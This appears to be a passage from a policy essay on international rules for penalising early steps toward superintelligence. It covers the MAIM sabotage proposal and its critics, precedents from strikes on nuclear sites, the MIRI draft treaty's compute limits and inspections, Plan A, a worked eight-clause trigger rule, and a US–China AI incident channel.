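The best-developed argument about punishing AI projects early concerns sabotage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at it. The threats would escalate from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres.

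Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the scheme on the ground that states will behave this way whether or not anyone plans for it. A country with sole control of superintelligence could build weapons its rivals couldn't match, and they wouldn't trust its promises not to use them. Frontier projects are also easy to damage. Their data centres are huge, hot and hard to bury, the companies' security is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Since the temptation to sabotage already exists, Hendrycks and Khoja argue, states should make sabotage more predictable by agreeing on which activities are most threatening and responding in stages. They also propose keeping data centres exposed to attack and adding inspections later.

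Their main example of a line worth enforcing is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. This comes before superintelligence but long after the first building site or chip purchase, so it resembles a capability trigger more than a precursor trigger.

### What the critics of sabotage say

David Abecassis, who helped propose the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, thinks this line is the latest that could be drawn. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, he notes that the same systems could write ordinary software one week and help disable a nuclear arsenal soon afterwards. AI also speeds up AI research gradually, so a government can take small steps without giving its rivals a good moment to object. He also thinks the plan is circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening to punish a breach,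 but they can't tell when a breach has occurred without inspections.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare the scheme with nuclear deterrence, which they think depends on seven conditions: a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, the victim knows who launched it, the victim's own weapons will probably survive, those weapons will probably get through, weapons stay under their owners' control, and everybody understands all this. They judge that four of these conditions are missing for AI sabotage and the other three are doubtful. They also point out that people regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. For the threat to work, governments would have to see building a large data centre as something like an act of war.

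The threat of retaliation can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese leader might risk American dominance rather than attack an American AI project. But a threat to retaliate against the attacker's own AI industry may not help much. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker AI industry to destroy the stronger one. Such a state would fear this exchange least when it had the most reason to start it.

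Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that rivals can observe chips, data centres and computing power more easily than new algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less of all three. If each side fears that it will fail to detect the other's breakthrough, each may conclude that the other is about to attack and that it should attack first. A false alarm could start this spiral as easily as a true one.

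In 2025, RAND's Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a different problem, with the penalty itself. A state that gives up its AI programme under threat of sabotage loses for certain what sabotage might have failed to destroy. If sabotage works 70% of the time, carrying on leaves a 30% chance of keeping the programme, so a threat merely to destroy it gives the state no reason to stop. The state would have to fear some further loss, such as wasted spending or wider attacks. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would work even that well. He cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant around 2010, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, which he admits are few, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them.

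### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if nobody had proposed a deterrence scheme, and that announced stages and regular talks would make mistakes less likely. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals, for example, have suggested they might use nuclear weapons after a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how devastating, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

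One reply to RAND's point about the penalty is that threats can be useful without stopping a project. A government that expected sabotage would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and it might choose less alarming research methods. If it shut out inspectors and fortified its data centres despite the threat, the other governments would have good evidence of its intentions.

The disagreement is over whether states would sabotage one another by default. If they would, organising the threats could reduce the danger. Otherwise, announcing threats could create it. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, nobody seems to have threatened or sabotaged rival AI projects so far. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments grasp the stakes, which is possible but hard to test in advance. The power-grid example is weak evidence, because rivals may have had many reasons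 not to attack the grid.

The two sides agree more closely on early triggers. Abecassis would move the line back to advanced chip-making or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which are easier to monitor, and accept that some of AI's benefits would come later. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a recursion proves too late a line, the inspections they propose could help states commit to earlier lines that leave more time. Neither position requires the early penalty to be an attack.

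### Which objections apply to sanctions?

A joint AGI project would probably start with non-violent penalties, such as stopping chip deliveries or cutting off access to the shared model. Some of the objections to sabotage lose most of their force against these, but others apply just as strongly:

| Objection to sabotage | Does it apply to sanctions on early steps? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can say exactly when a rival has crossed the line | Less. Members can count chips and list declared sites, although a state can still creep past a number |
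| Rivals can't observe progress in AI | Less for buildings and chips, but fully for better algorithms |
| The target may retaliate and start a war | Much less, except for a total embargo on a state that sees no way back |
| The target may not know who attacked it, or why | No. Members announce sanctions and give their reasons |
| Building data centres is normal business | Less, if the target has itself agreed to declare them |
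| The response only delays the project | Yes. A state with enough chips can carry on |
| The target loses nothing extra by defying the threat | Yes, if the penalty only ends the forbidden project |

The last row is a serious problem for a member that expects to win the race. Losing chip deliveries would leave it little worse off than complying, since it would have to give up the forbidden project either way. But the other members of a joint project could also shut the defector out of a shared laboratory and its most capable model, and take back its share of the pooled chips. A state outside the project has none of this to lose, so RAND's objection applies more strongly to the rivalry that MAIM was written for than to members of the same project.

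Sanctions also give the accused state time to clear its name. If the accusation turns out to be wrong, members can resume chip deliveries, but they can't undo the bombing of a data centre. By the earlier figures, about three in four alarms based on a single early sign would be false, so this is probably the best reason to keep force out of the first response.

### Preparing to intervene

The idea of acting early against a rival's AI project has entered mainstream policy work in Washington. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, examines how AGI might affect rivalry between the United States and China. It supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether it is coming, and considers what each government would face while both pursue it, when one gets close, when one has it, and when both do.

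The study's summary recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier systems. Tracking inputs would provide the information for a precursor trigger, and tracking performance the information for a capability trigger. The summary also urges talks with allies and with China that cover AGI. It recommends that officials rehearse an American intervention against a Chinese AGI project, including its timing and methods, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A rehearsal could usefully show officials before a crisis how weak their evidence was likely to be, but it could also leave them with a plan that they were tempted to use.

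CNAS also warns against assuming that AGI would bring dominance. A country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and some attempts might fail. The stages could blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. Both points weaken a rival's case for attacking, because it would have more time than a sudden shift in power implies and be less sure when to act.

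Press coverage concentrated on force, though the remarks it reported are not American policy. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the study's lead author, Jacob Stokes, thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. The quoted passages are milder than the headline, since they list attacks as options and rank them by risk. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that Stokes said at an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should examine how Washington might disrupt China's efforts. Citing the South China Morning Post, Azernews adds that he wanted officials to work out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures.

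The reaction in China shows how others may interpret such planning. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in China's state-run Global Times, said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It warned that the ideas could become official policy, since former officials founded the think tank and its staff move in and out of government. It also objected that any country's supercomputers or chip plants could then be labelled a strategic threat. A state newspaper has its own reasons for outrage, but the last objection is fair when one government draws the line for another. A line that both had accepted in a treaty, with inspectors to apply it, would be harder to portray as an excuse for attack.

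### What strikes on nuclear sites achieved

There is no record of a state attacking another's AI project to stop it from gaining an advantage, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They reported in 2010 that states were more likely to do so if the two countries had a violent conflict in the past, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies differed widely. Because attackers were reacting to which country was building as well as to what it built, a trigger that allowed force would probably be used most against members' existing enemies, whatever its wording.

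Some governments considered an attack and decided against it. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed bombing China's nuclear sites and tried without success to interest Moscow in joint action. China tested a bomb in October 1964. Washington had feared that a nuclear China would be much more aggressive, but the two countries were talking to each other within a decade. A large shift in power doesn't always bring the disaster that would have justified a war, though nobody in 1964 could have known how this one would turn out.

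Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the case most often cited as a success. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian historian of Iraq's weapons programmes, disputed this in 2011, using Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion. She found that the French-built reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, that inspectors and French engineers would have been watching it, and that Iraq had not yet organised a dedicated weapons programme. On her account, the attack led Iraq's leaders to start a secret programme to enrich uranium, which outsiders failed to detect for ten years.

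Defenders of the attack reply that it closed off the plutonium route, and that Iraq might otherwise have had a working reactor when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. They have a point, since the secret programme had produced very little enriched uranium by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is stronger on Iraq's motives than on what Iraq would have built if Israel had not attacked. But the motives matter for a precursor trigger, because the attack came at an early, ambiguous stage and turned a government that was keeping its options open into one determined to get a bomb.

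By contrast, Syria didn't retaliate when Israel destroyed its nearly finished reactor in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and nobody has shown that Syria rebuilt it. Syria had built the reactor in secret with North Korean help. Israel said nothing publicly about the attack for more than ten years, which let the Syrian government pretend that little had happened. Critics of MAIM count deniability as a weakness, but it helped here. Syria also depended on foreign designers and had much less to fall back on than Iran would have in 2025.

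On 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites. The United States joined on 22 June, striking the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. In a leaked early assessment, American military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

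The attack damaged Iran's known nuclear plants, but how much it set back Iran's program is less clear than how much it hurt outside monitoring. Iran's parliament voted within days to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. In November 2025 the agency still couldn't verify what had happened to the material that mattered most, Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium, which it had measured regularly until the war.

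The strikes did not settle the conflict either. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, aiming at its military and senior leaders, according to *Data Center Warfare* (Kollars, 2026). Iran answered with missiles and drones against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East, and hit three Amazon Web Services facilities. Commercial data centres have therefore already been targets in a war, in countries that had not started it. The 2026 attack went well beyond nuclear sites, so it is poor evidence about preventive strikes alone. Outsiders can't say with confidence how far the two campaigns set back Iran's nuclear programme, because inspections are still limited.

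Losing the ability to monitor a programme would be especially harmful under a rule that depends on noticing early steps. In the earlier example of a 12-month build, if a member expelled inspectors after an attack and the detection lag grew from four months to ten, the margin for responding to the next violation would fall from eight months to two.

An attack on a data centre might still achieve more than an attack on a centrifuge hall. Iran makes its own centrifuges and has replaced them before, but most countries can't make advanced AI chips, so a defector that lost 100,000 of them might wait years for more. But it would keep its researchers and model weights, and could carry on with any chips it had elsewhere. The countries that make the chips can impose much of the same loss earlier and without violence by refusing to deliver them.

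## What would a workable trigger rule contain?

A workable rule would treat an unreported cluster as a breach whatever its purpose, set deadlines in days, and begin with a penalty that members can undo. Members would settle most of these terms before anyone came under suspicion, because time spent arguing after an alarm would leave less time to respond. Two published designs contain many of the necessary provisions. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has precise limits and inspection deadlines but doesn't settle the penalties. Plan A has a very fast penalty but almost no procedure for deciding when to use it.

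### Limits and inspections in the MIRI draft

The draft exists in two versions, the paper by Scher and colleagues and a treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both set a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training, and the treaty text also limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first send a new international agency the training code and an estimate of the computation. The run may go ahead if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline.

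The limit on unmonitored chips fits these ceilings. Sixteen H100 chips at full speed would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 50,000 would need less than six hours. A run at a large hidden site would probably pass the ceiling before anyone noticed, so the draft relies mainly on knowing where the chips are.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one job. This definition would settle the earlier dispute over a firm with 6,000 chips in each of two buildings, since almost any fibre link between data centres exceeds that limit. But it would also group together sites that only exchange ordinary business traffic.

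Members would have 120 days to move their clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of locations and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

A member that suspects another can demand an explanation. The accused must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The agency's council can also vote by majority to order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials can watch it and search vehicles that leave. Each country would face at most 20 such visits a year, unless the council raised the limit. The host and the accuser must both approve the inspectors, so a host could stall by rejecting names.

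The Chemical Weapons Convention has a lower threshold for action. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so an easy procedure doesn't ensure that governments will use it.

Once the council has found a violation, it may order extra monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The treaty sets no deadline for the finding and no fixed penalties for breaches. The procedure is therefore quick up to the inspection but could take months afterwards.

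Any member government with "credible evidence" that somebody is working toward superintelligence in breach of the limits may also take Protective Actions itself, without waiting for the council. It should treat them as a last resort and, except in emergencies, try measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans first. It must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards. So in an urgent case, the decision would fall to whichever government had the means to attack.

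### Computers within a rival's reach

Plan A relies on what its designers call mutually assured compute destruction, which the research nonprofit Forethought describes in its critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop unless the rival kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. A government that caught the other cheating would cut off the messages and destroy the other's data centres, and would expect to lose its own in return. Each country would store, out of the rival's reach, about as much computing power as it had before the deal, so a defector would lose what it had added since.

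This would nearly eliminate the time a penalty needs to work. In the earlier example of diverted chips, members noticed within a month, but the penalty took six months to work and came a month too late. If it had taken a day, they would have had almost five months to spare.

Forethought doubts that a defector would need close to the eight months assumed there. Under Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI-driven research about five times faster. Forethought calculates that a burst that would otherwise last a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that took several days to notice could respond too late, and the defector might copy its model to safety before losing its data centres.

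The victim might also decide not to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Destruction would leave China worse placed, because in 2040 it would have a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much in storage. China would also have to destroy factories and robots, since the United States could otherwise rebuild quickly. Forethought suggests that governments might eventually let AI systems bomb data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would violate what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed about military decisions, and a single false alarm could wreck both economies.

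### Who decides?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticizing the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that Plan A describes how each country could destroy the other's computers but hardly says how they would settle disputes before that. Its main example is set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. More generally, the scenario's members ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

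The essay argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling everything by relative power, as with the World Trade Organization's dispute panels. Few governments would expose their economies to a rival without knowing what steps would come between a complaint and an attack. The essay also suggests that those steps are probably hard to agree on, because a tie-breaking procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. Members would also have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them that an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

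The AI Futures Project replied that its team had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness plus the threat of destruction would still be much better than no deal. It offered to adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. That is a fair answer for a scenario, but governments considering a treaty would want the procedure first. Friedman adds that governments would have to trust whoever judges disputes, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

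The two versions of the MIRI draft illustrate the difficulty. In the treaty text, the council has 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto, so eight smaller states could order an inspection in China or the United States. In the paper, the council starts with those two countries alone. If it decided by majority, either could block an inspection of itself. The great powers would probably reject the first arrangement, and the second wouldn't bind them. Members can reduce the problem by leaving as few decisions as possible to a vote.

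### A rule in eight clauses

The rule below is for the invented 12-member project used earlier, and it borrows several deadlines from the MIRI draft. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Each member declares its clusters and the serial numbers of its chips within 120 days of joining, and updates the list every 90 days. Inspectors can then ask whether a site is on the list, which is much easier than working out what it is for. The rule can't operate for the first four months, and it doesn't recover chips that a member hid before it joined.

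2. The owner reports a new site when it decides to build, or 180 days before the first chips arrive, whichever is earlier. The rule uses both dates because, as the earlier comparison of the IAEA's two codes showed, neither works for fast and slow builds alike. An honest company that could build in four months would have to wait about two months before starting.

3. The duty covers clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. If more than 10,000 chips are missing from a member's declared stock, members treat the gap as an unreported cluster. This second test is for a defector that spreads its chips among many small buildings. It is slow, because a gap could go unnoticed for up to 90 days between updates.

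4. The agreement lists acceptable explanations and the evidence for each. A company that registered late shows its purchase records, and one that claims to serve customers shows contracts and lets inspectors rerun a sample of its jobs. An owner whose chips have failed produces the chips. A military site is acceptable only if its government had declared its existence and power use beforehand. Good intentions aren't on the list, because nobody can check them. The accused government has five days to answer.

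5. An inspection follows unless three-quarters of the other members vote against it within two days. The host then has 24 hours to open the site, and inspectors report within 14 days. With the five days for an answer, that makes 22 days from first query to finding. North Korea, by contrast, bargained for months over access to Kumchang-ri.

6. Members may query a site on one sign, but they need two independent signs before they order an inspection, because most alarms based on a single sign would be false. To find a breach, inspectors must confirm with their own evidence that a cluster above the limit exists and isn't on the list. They needn't prove what it is for. A finding of forbidden training requires records or equipment from the site, or testimony from its staff. Turning inspectors away counts as a breach. Waiting for the second sign may take months, and this is the most expensive clause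 in time.

7. When the inspection is ordered, members stop new chip deliveries to the accused and require it to switch the site off. Similarly, under the MIRI treaty text, owners must switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. The measures end when inspectors clear the site, or after 60 days unless members renew them. They take effect within days if the accused cooperates. If it refuses, a halt to deliveries does nothing about chips already in the building.

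8. Heavier penalties depend on what the accused does next, so that a state caught with an undeclared cluster still has something to lose by training on it.

| What the accused does | What the others do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to report a lawful site | Add it to the list and impose a fixed fine | Payment |
| Gives inspectors the access they need | Hold chip deliveries and keep the site off | A clean report, or 60 days without renewal |
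| Turns inspectors away | Cut access to the shared model, move pooled chips elsewhere and begin trade sanctions | A full inspection |
| Trains a forbidden model | Widen the sanctions and keep its deposit | Verified surrender of the chips and an end to the work |

The last column borrows from the MIRI treaty text, which requires a government taking Protective Actions to say what would end them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also want states to know the order of escalation in advance, though the steps they propose are acts of sabotage. Members can restore deliveries and model access within days, and can refund a fine. They can't undo the destruction of a chip or the leak of a company secret, so those penalties shouldn't appear in the first two rows.

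The first steps don't require a vote in favour, which helps when governments would rather avoid a quarrel. But they are automatic only if chip-making countries have already written the delivery halt into their law. Otherwise, their cabinets would still have to decide on the halt after the 22 days.

### One site, two explanations

Suppose an owner breaks ground on an unreported site for 50,000 H100-equivalents on 1 January 2028 and finishes in four months. The site draws about 70 megawatts. By 1 May, analysts in another member state have satellite images of it and sales records showing that the chips went to an undeclared location. If the owner is covertly training a forbidden model, then under the earlier assumptions training would end on 1 November and the owner would gain a decisive advantage on 1 January 2029. Sanctions that take six months to work must begin by 1 July 2028 to take effect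 before then.

| Date in 2028 | Commercial site | Covert site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Another member sends a query | Another member sends a query |
| 6 May | The government says that a cloud company forgot to register | The government says the same |
| 8 May | No blocking vote; deliveries stop and the site switches off | Deliveries stop, but the site keeps running |
| 9 May | Inspectors enter | Guards turn inspectors away, and sanctions begin |
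| 23 May | Inspectors confirm the customers' work, and deliveries resume | The state has been without the shared model for two weeks |

The commercial owner loses 15 days of operation. If it rents out its chips at $2 an hour each, that is about $36 million in lost revenue, plus the fine for failing to report. This is a lot for a paperwork error, and some customers may need the service. Members could let a cooperative site keep running while inspectors watch it, though the owner might use the time to finish forbidden work. If the owner reported the site properly and the agency lost the form, members should pay for the stoppage.

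In the covert version, sanctions begin on 9 May and start to hurt by 9 November, about seven weeks before the defector would be out of reach. But by 9 November training has been over for eight days, and the defector has the model. The clauses make the sanctions hurt before the defector is out of reach, but they can't guarantee that the defector's loss of the shared laboratory and much of its foreign trade will outweigh what it expects to gain in the remaining weeks.

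A more careful defector would let the inspectors in and run ordinary customers' jobs for two weeks. The inspectors would then leave monitoring equipment behind and put the site on the list. To start forbidden training, the owner would have to disable or deceive the equipment, which would put it in the same position as a member diverting declared chips. That member needs eight months. The other members need 22 days for procedure and six months for sanctions, so they would have to notice within about 39 days. If detection took one month, they would have roughly a week to spare.

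### When the inspection deadline is too long

In the covert case, members have 61 days between the query on 1 May and 1 July, the last useful date for starting sanctions. The answer, the blocking vote and the inspectors' report take 21 of those days, so the host can have at most 40 days to open the site.

If the agreement gave the host 90 days to admit inspectors, a covert owner would use all of them, admit the inspectors on 6 August and wait for their report on 20 August. Sanctions would start to work on 20 February 2029, seven weeks after the decisive advantage, even if everyone followed the inspection rule and the report was perfect. Members might start sanctions before the inspection, but they would then be punishing on the evidence that the inspection was supposed to test.

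The same 90 days would be harmless if the site took 12 months to build and analysts found it in month four, because sanctions could then begin as late as March 2029. The deadline therefore has to suit the fastest build that members think possible, and they have to shorten it as construction gets faster. Commercial secrecy is a reason to want a longer deadline, but a weaker one if members have agreed beforehand what inspectors may see.

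### Keeping the threshold up to date

A fixed threshold would weaken every year. If efficiency triples each year, as given earlier, then after two years about 1,100 chips could do what 10,000 could when members signed. An owner could then legally leave 9,999 chips off the list, though they could do as much as about 90,000 could at the start.

If the MIRI limit of 16 chips followed this trend, it would fall below one chip in about two and a half years. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. They also warn that progress comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, which is roughly two ordinary years of progress at once, and a timetable of yearly reductions would have missed it.

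Under the treaty text, the head of the agency can change the training and cluster limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Council members seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority. Changing the purpose of an article or the voting rules is an amendment, which any single member can block. This division is sensible because limits need to change faster than states can ratify treaties.

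A large member could still block a reduction. On a two-country council, either country could withhold its approval and let the old limit return after 30 days. On the 15-seat council, neither the United States nor China could do this alone, but either could refuse to apply the new limit at home or threaten to leave. A government might have ordinary motives for this, since each reduction would require many companies to report for the first time. A member with the best researchers could also hide a more efficient algorithm so that the existing limit looked adequate. The agency could test models trained under its rules, but those tests wouldn't cover a method it didn't know about.

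Members could reverse the default, as the Iran deal did with snapback, so that the limit falls by a factor of three each year unless three-quarters of them vote to hold it. A large member would then need allies to block a reduction, rather than just refusing its consent. However, the limit might fall faster than the danger justified. The first reduction, from 10,000 chips to about 3,300, would cover sites that use less than five megawatts, and their owners would need perhaps 90 days to register before members treated silence as a breach. A great power could still defy a limit under any voting rule, but under this one its refusal would be an open breach.

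### Could the US–China channel carry queries?

Washington and Beijing could use the AI incident channel they announced in September 2026 to ask about a suspicious site, but nothing published obliges either government to answer. The channel also appears to be unfinished. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 11 November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Shortly before the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described them as still trying to bring the idea closer to fruition. Global Times' report on the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued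 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks but doesn't mention a working line.

The public texts don't define an incident. One investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. A government that warns about its own runaway system is making an admission that helps both sides, but a question about somebody else's building is an accusation, and the government being called may prefer not to pick up. Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

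Either government might also know too little to answer. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no federal law requires American AI companies to report safety incidents. The White House accord that six of them signed in September sets no reporting deadlines. China's government has more power over its companies, but it splits supervision among several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill. If Beijing asked about a data centre in Texas, Washington might first have to ask the owner. A baseline declaration would solve this because it would already contain the answer.

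A line for routine questions has a good precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed offices that later exchanged the notices required by their arms treaties, including notices of inspections. The offices worked alongside the leaders' hotline, and staff handled most messages as ordinary business. The AI channel could develop similarly if each government named an office, accepted a deadline for replies and agreed that "incident" includes an unexplained cluster. *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two militaries are working on their own crisis line. Queries about data centres would probably be less alarming if they stayed off that line.

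An arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times. Relations over chips are also poor. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. For now, the channel could support little more than a voluntary exchange of queries with no penalty attached. Both governments would still learn how long an honest answer takes, which members of a later agreement would need to know to set the five-day deadline.
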